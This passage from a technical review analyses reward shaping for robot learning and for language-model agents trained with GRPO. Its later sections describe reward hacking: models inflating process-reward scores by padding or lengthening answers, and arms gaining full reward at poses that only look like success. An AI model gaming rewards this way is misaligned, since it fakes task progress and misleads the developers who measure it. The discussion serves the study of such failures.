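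These labels are accurate only if progress is steady. Suppose an arm pauses from step 40 to step 60 of a 100-step demonstration. The labels rise from 0.4 to 0.6 while nothing moves, and a network that minimises squared error predicts their average, 0.5. The potential therefore jumps from 0.39 to 0.5 when the pause begins and from 0.5 to 0.61 when it ends, with a plateau in between. An agent that doesn't pause gets two rewards of about 0.1 for ordinary movements.

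Random errors in Φ do the most damage to a learner with a short credit horizon. Suppose the task takes 100 equally productive steps and each estimate of Φ has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.05. One step adds 0.01 of real progress, but the error in its shaping reward has a standard deviation of 0.07. Over several steps, the intermediate errors almost cancel, just as the potentials do, so the error in the total stays near 0.07 while the progress adds up, reaching the same size after about seven steps.

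*Robo-Dopamine* instead trains its model on pairs of states to predict the "hop" from the earlier state to the later one. A positive hop is the fraction of the remaining distance to the goal that was covered, and a negative hop is the fraction of the progress so far that was lost. From a progress of 0.6, a hop of 0.5 leads to 0.8 and a hop of −0.5 leads to 0.3. Progress computed by chaining hops therefore stays between 0 and 1, but errors still accumulate over a long attempt.

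To limit this drift, the method averages the chained estimate with two direct comparisons, one with the starting state and one with the goal. Across three real-robot tasks, success averaged 85.0% with all three estimates, 70.0% with only the chained estimate, 65.7% with only the comparison to the start, and 62.5% with only the comparison to the goal.

A learned potential can also have false peaks in states unlike its training data, and an exploring agent will find some of them. The two direct comparisons tend to disagree in such states, so *Robo-Dopamine* includes an optional check that gives the new estimate less weight when they disagree. If they disagree strongly, the progress estimate does not change. This replaces a false peak with a plateau, which is safer but gives the agent no direction in unfamiliar states.

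The same model is also used to detect when the task is complete, and the arm receives the task reward of 1 once the model's estimate reaches 0.95. Potential-based shaping does not protect against errors in this detection, because they affect the task reward itself. If the arm finds a pose that scores 0.95 without completing the task, it gets the full reward for stopping there.

### Asking a model which picture is closer to the goal

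A vision-language model takes in pictures and text, so it can judge progress without any demonstrations. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, show such a model two pictures from the agent's own attempts and ask which is closer to a goal described in words. They train a network to give the preferred picture a higher score r, using

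P(i preferred to j) = exp(rᵢ) / (exp(rᵢ) + exp(rⱼ)).

The potential is the score squeezed into the range from 0 to 0.9, except in terminal states, where it is set to zero. As the agent explores, new labels are collected, the network is retrained and the stored shaping rewards are recalculated.

They used small models to save computing time, and the labels were often wrong. To measure how accurate the labels were, they compared 100 pictures from expert attempts in both orders. A model that always chose the same position would be right 49.5% of the time. The table also shows how the agents learned with the resulting potential.

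| Task | Correct labels | Labels choosing the second picture | Learning compared with the task reward alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Button-press | 59.4% | 81% | Much faster |
| Window-open | 54.7% | 94% | Faster |
| Drawer-open | 47.7% | 93% | Slightly better |
| Door-open | 48.5% | 89% | Slightly better |
| Microwave | 75.3% | 40% | Faster, but less reliable than on the first two tasks |
| Top-burner | 70.2% | 41% | Faster, but less reliable than on the first two tasks |
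| Light-switch | 60.4% | 56% | Faster, but less reliable than on the first two tasks |

On the first four tasks, the model mostly chose whichever picture came second. Because the pictures are in random order, these labels cancel out and the network learns similar scores for both pictures, which flattens the potential instead of tilting it the wrong way. Random mistakes have a similar effect. If the labels for two pictures are right 90% of the time and their scores are centred on zero, the best fit separates their potentials by 0.45. At 60% accuracy, the separation is only 0.09.

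Müller and Kudenko then replaced the model with a program that generated correct labels and flipped a chosen share of them. Over 20 runs per setting on the door task, more accurate labels led to faster learning, with a clear benefit at 60% accuracy and above. Agents given mostly wrong labels did worse than unshaped agents at first but eventually did better, even when every label was wrong.

They suggest that shaping made exploration more efficient even when it pointed the wrong way. The potential was always positive, which may have encouraged the agents to keep moving, as adding 5 to the maze's potential did.

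They also compared their method with one that adds the network's score directly to the task reward. Adding the score directly worked about as well on window-open and microwave, but it interfered with learning on button-press, top-burner and light-switch, where the agent could settle on a poor policy. The potential-based form makes labelling errors less harmful, but it can't provide guidance that is missing from the labels.

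### Potential collapse

Xu and colleagues argue that potential-based shaping can fail on long tasks even when the potential describes progress correctly. Their potential is a short program learned from five demonstrations. A tracker follows points on the gripper, the object and the target. A language model writes programs that turn these positions into a progress score, and an automatic search adjusts the numbers in each program. A program scores well if it identifies the current stage, rises over time and gives few negative shaping rewards. The last criterion discourages plateaus, because every step on a plateau where the potential is above zero earns a small negative reward, but it applies only to states that successful demonstrations visit.

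Xu and colleagues are concerned that the telescoping sum depends only on where an episode starts and ends. An arm that lifts an object and drops it on the last step gets almost the same total as if it had never grasped the object. They say this collapse of the potential prevents the critic from crediting partial success and makes training very unstable. They also blame uninformative gradients in basins (their word for the areas around local optima) and on plateaus.

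Their remedy is to remember the agent's best progress within the episode:

1. Divide the range of the potential into K equal levels, called milestones.
2. Record m, the highest milestone the agent has reached so far. It never falls, even if the potential does.
3. Give each milestone a bonus, and let Ψ(m) be the sum of the bonuses up to m.
4. Use Ψ as a second potential, so that the full reward for a step is

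R + [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + [γΨ(m′) − Ψ(m)].

Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps and γ is 0.99. A robot arm has ten milestones to reach, and each adds 0.1 to the potential, which starts at 0. The arm reaches nine, bringing the potential to 0.9, but drops the object on the last step, and the potential falls back to 0.

| | Ordinary shaping | Milestones, Ψ kept at the end | Milestones, Ψ set to zero at the end |
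| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shaping total if the arm never grasps | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shaping total if it drops the object at the end | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Shaping reward for the step with the drop | −0.90 | −0.91 | −1.80 |

The milestones distinguish the two attempts by 0.99¹⁰⁰ × 0.9 = 0.33, but only if Ψ keeps its value when the episode ends. Setting Ψ to zero at that point, which makes the invariance theorem hold for finite episodes, removes the difference.

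This does not contradict Xu and colleagues' proof that milestone shaping preserves the best policy, because the proof treats m as part of the state and concerns returns over an infinite horizon. If the episode continues after the drop, the arm loses 0.009 per step for holding nine milestones, and these losses eventually cancel the 0.33. Ordinary shaping removes the credit for partial progress at the moment of the drop, whereas milestone shaping removes it gradually, so the arm keeps some of it only if the episode ends before the losses cancel it.

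The potential an agent keeps when an episode ends can change which policy is best. Suppose a careful insertion takes 200 steps, while a rushed attempt reaches nine milestones and drops the peg at step 50, ending the episode. If the potentials keep their values at the end, the rushed attempt earns 0.99⁵⁰ × 0.9 = 0.54. The careful one earns about 0.14 from the task and 0.27 from the two potentials, or 0.40 in total, so failing quickly is the best policy under this reward.

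Both attempts in the table have zero value in the real task, so the theorem requires their shaping totals to be equal. Any method that permanently ranks failures by how far they got loses part of the theorem's guarantee.

### Whether equal totals cause the instability

The penalty for dropping the object stays at about −0.9 even with milestones, and a more accurate progress model doesn't reduce it either. *DenseReward* (2026), for example, trains a model on artificial failures, with progress labels that decrease when the gripper misses or the object falls. The better such a model detects a dropped object, the more abruptly its potential falls.

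This penalty may matter more than the total. Xu and colleagues train with RLPD, an algorithm that combines demonstrations with the robot's own experience and updates its critic from single stored steps, without comparing the totals of whole episodes. Early in training, the critic's estimate for lifting may rise because it includes the reward for the lift but not yet the later penalty. As the −0.9 spreads back through the estimates, the value of lifting falls again, and the arm may stop lifting. That would look like the instability they describe, but they don't report the critic's values, so this explanation is untested.

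To isolate the effect of milestones, they compared milestone shaping, ordinary potential-based shaping and using Φ directly as the reward on two simulated tasks, pulling a lever and inserting a peg from the side. Ordinary shaping was unstable, while agents learned faster and more steadily with milestone shaping.

This shows that milestones can help with the same learner, but not why. Milestones also make the shaping rewards larger, so a fair control would be ordinary shaping with a larger Φ. Another useful control would set Ψ to zero at the end of each episode. If milestones still helped, the credit left over for partial success could not be the reason. That credit is tiny in long episodes anyway. After 500 steps, the length Müller and Kudenko use for tasks from the same simulated collection, Meta-World, nine milestones would leave a credit of only 0.006.

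Xu and colleagues also compared complete methods on Meta-World, with three training runs per task. Their method reached 96% success on four simple tasks, a 22% improvement over the best alternative, and 42% on four difficult ones, nearly double the best alternative. They also trained a real Franka arm and tested it 20 times at each stage. The table compares their reward with a task-success signal alone and with ReWiND, a learned progress model trained on the same demonstrations plus a large robot dataset.

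| Task and training time | Task reward only | ReWiND | Milestone method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open a box, 20 minutes | 0/20 | 8/20 | 20/20 |
| Insert a peg, 20 minutes | 0/20 | 5/20 | 20/20 |
| Insert a peg, 60 minutes | 8/20 | 20/20 | 20/20 |
| Unscrew a bulb, 40 minutes | 0/20 | 0/20 | 3/20 |
| Unscrew a bulb, 60 minutes | 0/20 | 0/20 | 9/20 |

ReWiND also opened the box every time after 40 minutes, so on the first two tasks the main difference was speed. The reward still worked with the box moved, a different camera angle or a different box. After 30 minutes of new training in each of five such variants, the arm succeeded in 15 to 20 of 20 attempts, compared with 0 to 10 for ReWiND. These are strong results for the whole method, but they don't separate the effect of the milestones from that of the better potential.

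### Moving backwards, and milestones reached by mistake

Milestones give no direction inside a basin or on a plateau, because m changes only when the potential passes its previous best. Xu and colleagues recognise this limit for tasks that require backward moves. If a peg jams, for example, the arm has to pull it partly out and try a different angle. The ordinary shaping term penalises the withdrawal and the milestones don't compensate for it, so Xu and colleagues conclude that the combined reward discourages the recovery. The potential may also penalise workable alternatives to the demonstrations. If every demonstration attaches the legs of a table in one order, it may penalise other orders that work equally well.

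A learner with a long enough horizon or an accurate critic can get past this penalty, as at s2 in the maze. Suppose the peg jams at Φ = 0.8 and pulling back lowers the potential to 0.7. The withdrawal earns 0.99 × 0.7 − 0.8 = −0.107, and the return to 0.8 earns 0.99 × 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.092. The discounted total is −0.016, exactly the same as for staying jammed for two steps. The milestone terms are also the same.

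A noisy potential causes a different problem, because a milestone bonus given by mistake is not taken back. Suppose the true progress stays at 0.8 for 100 steps, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05. Each estimate has a 2.3% chance of exceeding 0.9, so over 100 steps the arm has about a 90% chance of receiving the ninth milestone bonus by mistake. When it actually reaches 0.9 later in the episode, it gets no further bonus. Ordinary shaping would have subtracted the false reward as soon as the estimate fell.

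### Why raw progress differences mislead

Paying the raw increase in progress, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), adds a small bias to each step, as it did for the running humanoid. *Robo-Dopamine* derives how this bias adds up under a discounted return:

Σ γᵗ[Φ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)] = −Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ) Σ γᵗΦ(s_{t+1}),

where both sums start at t = 0 and never end. The last term pays the agent for every step that it spends in a state with high progress. An arm that takes 50 steps to reach Φ = 0.9 and stays there forever collects 0.71, compared with 0 under exact shaping. Raw differences also give credit for partial success. The 100-step attempt that ends in a drop would earn about 0.24 if its progress rose steadily until then.

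In the same three-task experiment, removing the policy-invariant shaping lowered average success from 85.0% to 41.3%, and the robots tended to stop at "good-enough" states.

That is a large effect, but the missing discount factor may not be the only cause. The derivation covers only progress differences, not the reward of 1 for finishing. If the robots in the weaker condition didn't get that reward either, its absence could explain part of the drop. Jeon and colleagues got good results on the running humanoid when they left out the discount factor but kept the basic reward.

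The shaping also raised success rates much more on real robots than in simulation. Across eight real tasks, *Robo-Dopamine* reached 95.2% success, compared with 68.0% for reinforcement learning with a sparse reward. Across ten simulated tasks, it reached 81.0%, compared with 79.9% for sparse reward, but shaping reduced the number of attempts needed from 560 to 395.

### The agent's own values as a potential

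Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, use the agent's current value estimate as the potential, multiplied by a constant η:

Φ(s) = ηV(s).

The potential changes whenever the agent's values do. Substituting it into the temporal-difference error shows what the shaping does in the simplest case, where the agent learns state values:

r + γηV(s′) − ηV(s) + γV(s′) − V(s) = (1 + η)[r/(1 + η) + γV(s′) − V(s)].

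This is the ordinary error with smaller rewards and a larger learning rate. For η = 2, the rewards are a third as large and each update is three times as large. The potential adds no knowledge of the task. If all values are zero and the agent has never received a reward, every shaping reward is also zero, so this method can't help the agent find its first success.

The larger updates also magnify the critic's mistakes. If η is 2 and the critic overestimates the next state's value by 0.1, the ordinary error rises by 0.099 and the shaped error by 0.297.

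For tabular Q-learning, Adamczyk and colleagues prove that the values converge if η lies between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). A positive η shrinks the best value of every state to 1/(1 + η) of its usual size but leaves the differences between actions unchanged. Those differences are then larger relative to the values, which may make it easier for a network to tell actions apart.

At γ = 0.99, however, the upper limit on η is only 0.005, so the proof does not cover the values that worked in practice, which were hundreds of times larger. In a small grid with γ = 0.8, learning kept improving as η rose to about three times the limit, where it needed roughly 20% fewer steps.

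Adamczyk and colleagues tested the method with DQN on 40 Atari games, using six values of η from 0.5 to 10 and five runs per setting. With the best η for each game, the score improved by more than 10% in 21 games and more than doubled in five. It fell in six games even with the best η. Choosing the best of six noisy results exaggerates the gains, but the results across all games also improved, from about 45% to 60% of the human level. An η of about 2 worked best overall, and larger values did worse.

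They don't explain why performance got worse in particular games. Either a change in the effective learning rate or feedback from incorrect values would improve performance in some games and hurt it in others. Comparing the method with DQN at several learning rates would help distinguish these explanations.

### Giving the critic better early estimates

Human demonstrations can improve the critic without any change to the reward. *ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate value network on successful human behaviour and on attempts that a person marked as beyond recovery. On states from the successful behaviour, it penalises the robot's critic for assigning the suggested action a lower value than this network does. Higher values are not penalised, so the critic can still learn that the robot has found a better way.

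They tested this on a real robot that has to pick up two branches of a cable and route them into slots in a fixed order. The robot gets a reward for completing the task and a small penalty for each step. To see what the critic had learned, they took one successful 57-step attempt from late in training and compared the critic's estimates with the return that followed.

After about five minutes of training, the ordinary critic was reasonably accurate near the end of the attempt but greatly undervalued earlier states. Its average error was 0.648, compared with 0.136 for the critic with human guidance. The guided critic overestimated some states at first but became accurate after 45 to 55 minutes, when the ordinary critic still undervalued much of the early part of the attempt.

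Removing the value guidance reduced the final success rate from 95.0% to 46.7%. The task reward was the same in both versions, so better value estimates helped the robot complete a long task with sparse reward. However, the critic comparison uses one selected attempt, and the success rates come from 60 tests of the final policies, not from repeated training runs. Both versions also kept a policy learned from human behaviour, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of value guidance alone.

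### Scores that a clock can win

Training a robot with every candidate reward takes a lot of resources, so researchers first test rewards on recorded attempts. They often score a reward by the correlation between its predicted progress and elapsed time on successful attempts. Xu and colleagues show that this score can be misleading. They replaced their program with a transformer, a type of neural network, and trained it on the same tracked points with the same objective. Its correlation with time was 0.99, slightly higher than the program's 0.97.

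They then asked each model to rank a mix of ten successful, ten partly successful and ten random attempts. The transformer's ranking had a correlation of only 0.60 with the ranking from the simulator's reward, compared with 0.80 for the program's. The transformer had learned how successful demonstrations unfold but was worse at recognising failures. Another model had a correlation of 0.86 with time and 0.01 with the simulator's ranking. They didn't train robots with the transformer's potential, so its effect on learning is unknown.

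Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, tested 27 reward models on 1,117 videos of real robots. People labelled when each part of a task succeeded and when the robot lost progress. The next table shows three scores for some of the models. The ranking score compares a model's final predictions with how much of the task the robot completed. The last column combines the share of progress losses the model detected with the share of its alarms that were correct, with 1 as a perfect score.

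| Model | Correlation with time | Ranking of final results | Detection of lost progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A clock that ignores the video | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.807 | 0.314 | 0.072 |
| Robometer-4B | 0.832 | 0.473 | 0.214 |
| *Robo-Dopamine*, 8B model | 0.389 | 0.263 | 0.211 |
| VLAC-Cut-30B | 0.695 | 0.261 | 0.272 |
| Flora-Rewarder-27B | 0.915 | 0.572 | 0.252 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, given the whole video | 0.898 | 0.695 | 0.366 |

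The clock correlates with time better than every model but fails the other two tests. *FLORA* (2026), which is unrelated to Xu's method, introduces Flora-Rewarder and reports a correlation of almost 0.99 on a standard benchmark. It also warns that public benchmarks don't test whether a model can identify when a robot fails.

The models failed in different ways, so they would produce differently shaped potentials. RoboReward gives only five grades, and its output stayed the same in about three-quarters of the one-second intervals where progress changed. As a potential, it would have long plateaus separated by jumps. Most of the models built for robots instead fluctuated too much. The typical one predicted falling progress in a quarter of the intervals where progress rose. General models that received the whole video rarely predicted a fall in progress, so they missed most of the real ones.

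Liang and colleagues also tested whether failed attempts received final scores as high as a typical success. In these attempts, the robot made the right movement without the required effect, or broke an instruction, for example by putting an object in the wrong place. VLAC-Cut and two other models scored at least half of these failures that high, while GPT-6.1 Sol, Robometer and Flora-Rewarder did so for few of them. But VLAC-Cut was the best of the specialised single-camera models at detecting lost progress, so a model that does well on one test can do poorly on the other.

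Making a model more cautious can remove useful guidance. *ARS* (2026) tests for false progress by pairing a video with the wrong instruction and measuring how often predicted progress does not rise by more than a chosen tolerance. A model whose predictions never change gets a perfect score, so the test also measures how much of a correct expert attempt the model recognises as progress. If real progress is 0.01 per interval, a tolerance of 0.02 removes it along with the false progress.

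### What these scores predict about training

Xu and colleagues report that rewards with better correlation and ranking scores also trained robots faster, but they compared only four learned rewards, which differed in many other ways. Müller and Kudenko found a clearer link between accuracy and learning in their experiment with flipped labels, because they changed only the labels.

Across tasks, that link was much weaker. Labels that were only 59.4% correct still led to faster learning on button-press than an expert-written reward did. Labels that were 75.3% correct led to slower and less reliable learning on the microwave task, which has a more complicated robot and scene. Accuracy on recorded pictures doesn't measure how hard the remaining exploration is or how the learner responds to errors.

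Successful training doesn't prove that a potential is accurate. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), a survey, points out that a reward can be useful without measuring progress correctly, and that a model may recognise success reliably but still be a poor guide for planning because its output is sparse or discontinuous.

Training differs from tests on recorded attempts mainly in that the robot changes its behaviour in response to the reward. Liang and colleagues found that the best reward models were good enough to select the most complete attempt from a recorded set, where errors in the middle of an attempt matter little. During training, however, those errors can push the policy towards states that the model overrates. They cite the CriticHack experiment, in which training against a fixed learned reward could increase both successful attempts and attempts with the wrong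 object. They recommend testing a reward model first on choosing between actions, then on rejecting known bad behaviour and on small, controlled policy updates, before using it for full training.

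## Training runs of language-model agents

A language-model agent acts by writing text, such as a search query or a command to a shopping site, and reads the result before writing again. Developers often train these agents without a critic, because a second network as large as the language model would need a lot of memory. Instead, the agent attempts the same task several times and the algorithm compares the attempts with one another. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a widely used method of this kind.

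### Groups that teach nothing

In GRPO, the advantage of attempt i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) gives the example of four attempts at a maths question that score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The scores have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, so the correct attempts have an advantage of 1 and the wrong ones −1. Every token (a short piece of text) in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage.

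If all the attempts in a group score the same, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on the policy. Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at a task, each with a 1% chance of success. All eight fail with probability 0.99⁸, or about 92%, so only about one group in thirteen affects the policy. The same thing happens when the agent almost always succeeds.

| Success rate | Groups of eight with identical scores |
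| --- | --- |
| 1% | 92% |
| 5% | 66% |
| 10% | 43% |
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 99% | 92% |

Solving the problem with larger groups takes many attempts. With 64 attempts at the same task, the agent still has a 53% chance of failing every time, and it averages 0.64 successes, the same as with eight groups of eight.

On this plateau, the exact gradient may point clearly towards success, but most samples contain no success from which to estimate it. The bidding agent had the same difficulty once its bids had fallen too low. In the exponentially flat region in the theory, by contrast, even the exact gradient is tiny.

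A shaped reward can give failed attempts different scores, but dividing by the standard deviation changes its strength. If one attempt in eight succeeds, its advantage is 2.65 and the others have −0.38. If all eight fail and one of them earns a shaping reward of 0.01, the advantages are the same as in the first case. A term that the designer considers negligible can therefore determine the whole update when the attempts' rewards are otherwise equal. Verma notes that a variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division.

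### Telling a plateau from a finished run

Verma nearly stopped a healthy run because of these empty groups. The run trained a 32-billion-parameter model on competition maths, with eight attempts per problem and a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The reward and the loss were both exactly zero on about 70% of the training steps. On the other steps, the average reward was 0.48 and the model was learning steadily.

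Judging by those two numbers, the model probably had almost no chance on many of the problems and solved others about half the time. If all the problems had been equally hard, a success rate of 4.4% would have left 70% of steps empty with one group per step, but the remaining steps would have averaged only about 0.15, and even less with more groups per step. This was a maths run rather than an agent run, but the same arithmetic applies to both.

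Verma recommends logging the share of groups in which all scores are identical. If a run levels off and most groups are like this, the reward has stopped providing a signal and needs changing. If scores still vary within groups and the average is near a sensible ceiling, the run is saturated and the model has learned what it can from the task.

That rule can flag a successful run as a failing one. In Verma's run on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, accuracy rose from 81.7% to 94.6% by step 100 and was 94.9% at step 250, which Verma calls saturation. Yet at 95% accuracy, about two-thirds of groups of eight would have identical scores even if every problem were equally hard. Verma also suggests logging all-right and all-wrong groups separately, which is a better test. If most groups are all-right, the model has little left to learn from its current tasks, whereas mostly all-wrong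 groups indicate a plateau.

Even with these counts, it is impossible to tell a success rate of zero from one of 0.01%. In Verma's first serious attempt, the reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps, and the agent began to learn only when training started from an easier task.

### A potential over subgoals

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, use partial credit to separate failed attempts. Their method, DARS, works as follows:

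1. It splits a task into M conditions and records which ones depend on others. To buy a lotion, for example, the agent needs the right product, size, scent and price. Size and scent depend on the product, but price does not.
2. After each attempt, a second language model marks the steps that established, broke or repaired a condition.
3. The potential is Φ = (1/M) Σ Sᵢwᵢ. Sᵢ is 1 if condition i is established and not broken, and 0 otherwise. The weight wᵢ is 1 unless something that the condition depends on is broken. In that case it is e^(−λd), where d is the number of links to the nearest broken condition.
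4. Each step earns the change in Φ, cut off at κ in either direction and multiplied by a constant. In most runs κ was 0.3.

If all four conditions hold and λ is 1, the potential falls from 1 to 0.43 when the agent switches to a body wash. The switch breaks the product condition and reduces the credit for size and scent to 37% of what it was, but doesn't change the credit for price.

The cutoff can let the agent gain reward by breaking a condition and repairing it. Without the cutoff, the rewards for a whole attempt add up to the final potential, so the penalty for the break and the reward for the repair cancel out. Switching to the body wash lowers the potential by 0.57, but the cutoff limits the penalty to 0.3. If the agent repairs the mistake in one step and confirms the right product in the next, the potential rises by 0.32 and then by 0.25, and the agent receives rewards of 0.3 and 0.25.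 The detour therefore adds 0.25 to its total reward. Chen and colleagues recognise that the cutoff can prevent the rewards from cancelling out, and they don't claim that DARS preserves the best policy.

As in the maze, such loops earn much more reward under one-sided credit, which rewards progress and ignores losses. With the same cutoff, the detour would earn 0.55, because the agent would lose nothing by switching to the body wash.

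Signed credit didn't prevent every problem of this kind. On questions that require a search engine, an agent with DARS credit eventually searched repeatedly without answering. Extra terms for committing to an answer, used without DARS credit, made the agent stop searching. Only the combination of the two beat the baseline, getting 41.6% of answers correct compared with 39.5%.

Some of their comparisons changed only the reward, which makes those comparisons good evidence that its shape matters. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, success fell from 63.2% to 49.0% when they replaced the dependency graph with a single chain, in which an early mistake reduces the credit for everything after it. On ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks, they varied how much credit dependent work lost after a mistake. Peak success was 90.2% with no reduction, 94.3% with λ = 0.5, 91.4% with λ = 1, and 84.2%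 when dependent work lost all its credit.

The advantage over training without DARS was less consistent. The baseline was GiGPO, a version of GRPO that also compares actions taken in the same situation. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, DARS reached 96.9% on ALFWorld against the baseline's 86.9%, but each figure comes from a single training run. With 7 billion parameters, the gap was only half a point because the baseline already succeeded 98.1% of the time. On WebShop, shaping made the smaller model learn faster but gave it no lasting advantage. It led by five points at step 150, and the baseline had caught up by step 200.

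### Contradictory updates on long tasks

GRPO gives every action in an attempt the same advantage, so a good early action gets a negative advantage if the agent makes a mistake later. Wang, Yan and colleagues measured how often this happens on ALFWorld in *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026). At the peak during training, more than 40% of actions had a positive advantage in one attempt and a negative one in another, although the agent took them in identical situations.

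They argue that long tasks make this worse because more can go wrong after a good action. The 40% figure doesn't test that argument directly, because it is a peak over training, not a comparison of short and long tasks. GRPO's success rates are consistent with the argument, at 76.7% on tasks that need at most four steps and 53.5% on those that need more than seven, but long tasks are harder for other reasons too.

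An action that leads to success 60% of the time should sometimes get a negative advantage, so contradictory updates are not in themselves mistakes. Their average over many attempts still has the right sign, but gradient variance means the agent needs more attempts to estimate it.

Wang and colleagues designed BEACON to reduce this noise. It splits each attempt into segments at milestones, such as picking up the right object, which it identifies from the game's feedback. An action k steps before a reached milestone earns a fixed reward multiplied by 0.95ᵏ. BEACON subtracts from this reward the average reward per step among the attempts that reached the same milestone, and adds the difference to GRPO's usual advantage. A later failure does not affect this added term.

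With the smaller model, BEACON succeeded on 92.9% of the long tasks. Over 150 iterations, the share of attempts with an advantage near zero fell from almost 100% to about 55% under GRPO, and from 45% to about 10% under BEACON. BEACON therefore reduced both the noise and the number of empty groups, and the results don't show which mattered more.

The following table shows what happened when they removed parts of the method.

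| Version | ALFWorld | WebShop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full method | 91.4% | 75.6% |
| Half of the milestones missing | 82.8% | 68.3% |
| Milestones at random positions | 74.2% | 57.6% |
| Reward only at the milestone itself | 81.2% | 62.1% |
| Same reward for every action before a milestone | 71.8% | 64.1% |
| No comparison of final outcomes | 23.4% | 67.9% |
| GRPO | 72.8% | 56.8% |

Random milestones barely helped, so most of the benefit came from placing milestones where real progress occurs. Without the comparison of final outcomes, the ALFWorld agent learned to reach milestones in ways that often made the task fail. The WebShop agent still did better without this comparison than an agent trained with GRPO, because WebShop's milestones lead more directly to the right purchase.

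Wang and colleagues say that equal rewards before a milestone produce misleading gradients, but their formula suggests a simpler explanation. If every action earns the same reward, subtracting the per-step average leaves zero, so only GRPO's advantage remains. This fits the ALFWorld result, but on WebShop the equal-reward version beat GRPO by seven points. Either the code differs from the formula, or two runs of practically the same method can differ by that much. If the gap is due to chance, differences of a few points elsewhere in the table are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

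### Dense, partial and sparse rewards

BEACON changed the reward and the advantage calculation together. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) varied them separately on TravelPlanner, where an agent looks up flights, hotels and restaurants and writes an itinerary. The itinerary must follow commonsense rules, such as not inventing a hotel, and meet the user's requirements, such as a budget.

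The study compared four rewards, all given at the end of an attempt. The sparse reward is 1 if the itinerary meets every condition. The partial reward adds a point for following all the commonsense rules and another for meeting all the user's requirements. The dense reward also adds the proportion of conditions met in each category. The staged reward starts dense and becomes sparse during training. The table shows success on 1,000 test tasks.

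| Model size | Dense | Partial | Sparse | Staged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 billion | 33.1% | 30.1% | 33.8% | 34.9% |
| 3 billion | 47.0% | 48.2% | 46.6% | 49.9% |
| 7 billion | 62.8% | 58.9% | 60.9% | 57.0% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that small models need staged rewards, large ones do better with dense rewards, and sparse rewards are never the best choice. The results support a weaker conclusion, because the sparse reward came within 1.1, 3.3 and 1.9 points of the best one. With 1,000 test tasks, chance alone produces differences of about two points, and variation between training runs would add to that. The gap of almost six points between dense and staged rewards for the largest model is more convincing.

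Sparse rewards probably worked because the agents could already solve some tasks. The original models had success rates of 0% to 0.1%, but Wu and colleagues first trained them to imitate successful attempts, which raised the rates to 6.9%, 12.2% and 19.7%. If all tasks were equally hard, about 56%, 35% and 17% of groups of eight attempts would contain no success, which would leave enough groups to learn from.

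For the smallest model, the choice of algorithm mattered at least as much as the reward. With the partial reward, GRPO reached 30.1% success. DAPO, which discards groups with identical rewards, reached 36.9%, and ARPO, which makes additional attempts from points where the model is uncertain, reached 37.5%. Changing the reward under GRPO raised success by at most 4.8 points. For the 7-billion-parameter model, GRPO outperformed both DAPO and ARPO.

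The difficulty of the training tasks had a larger effect than either. The 3-billion-parameter model reached 49.9% after training on a mixture of tasks but only 25.9% after training on hard tasks alone. Wu and colleagues attribute the lower score to sparse rewards, because success on hard tasks is rare. But these runs used the staged reward, which is dense at first, so sparsity could have hurt learning only later in training. A run with hard tasks and a dense reward throughout would test their explanation.

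Dense rewards also hurt performance outside the task. The 7-billion-parameter model answered 41.9% of general knowledge questions correctly after imitation, 36.7% after training with the dense reward, and 42.9% after training with the partial reward.

### Collapse while the reward keeps rising

When success collapses, logs of both training reward and task success help narrow down the cause. If the reward stays high or rises while success falls, the agent is probably exploiting the reward. If both fall, exploitation is a poor explanation, because the agent is doing worse by the measure it was trained on.

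Many of the rising-reward cases involve a process reward model, which scores the steps of an answer as well as, or instead of, the result. *PAPO* (2026) reports that a model trained only on process rewards reached 44.0% accuracy by step 300. Its answers then became much longer, because longer answers scored higher. After step 600, accuracy fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 steps, while the reward approached its maximum of 1.0. Once every answer scores 1.0, the rewards within each group are identical and GRPO has no signal with which to recover.

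Multiplying the process score by 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one prevented this collapse. This is a useful control because it changed the reward but kept the process scores, and it is strong evidence that exploitation, rather than gradient variance, caused the collapse.

A model can also exploit the way the algorithm combines step scores. If the algorithm adds them up, every extra step with a positive score raises the total. *Stop Summation* (2025) found that adding scores made a model write more "thinking" steps and fewer attempts at a solution, because the thinking steps scored higher. It proposes using the lowest score instead, which extra steps can never raise.

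Using the lowest score didn't make training safe by itself. With process rewards twice as large, a run of the proposed method collapsed at step 365, with sharp falls in both reward and accuracy. That run used the lowest score rather than the sum, so its collapse isn't evidence against summing. In another case, the baseline that the algorithm subtracted penalised answers with more steps, and the model learned to write one enormous step. The reward model's scores had not changed, and the exploit came from how the algorithm turned them into advantages.

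Averaging step scores can also reward padding. If an answer has two correct steps and one wrong one, its average is 0.67, and adding three trivial correct steps raises it to 0.83 without improving the solution. *ScalePRM* (2025) gave the step average 40% of the weight and a verdict on the answer 60%, and both the reward and the number of steps rose throughout training. Under another rule with no penalty related to the number of steps, the model instead wrote its solutions as a single step. The number of steps is therefore worth logging alongside the reward.

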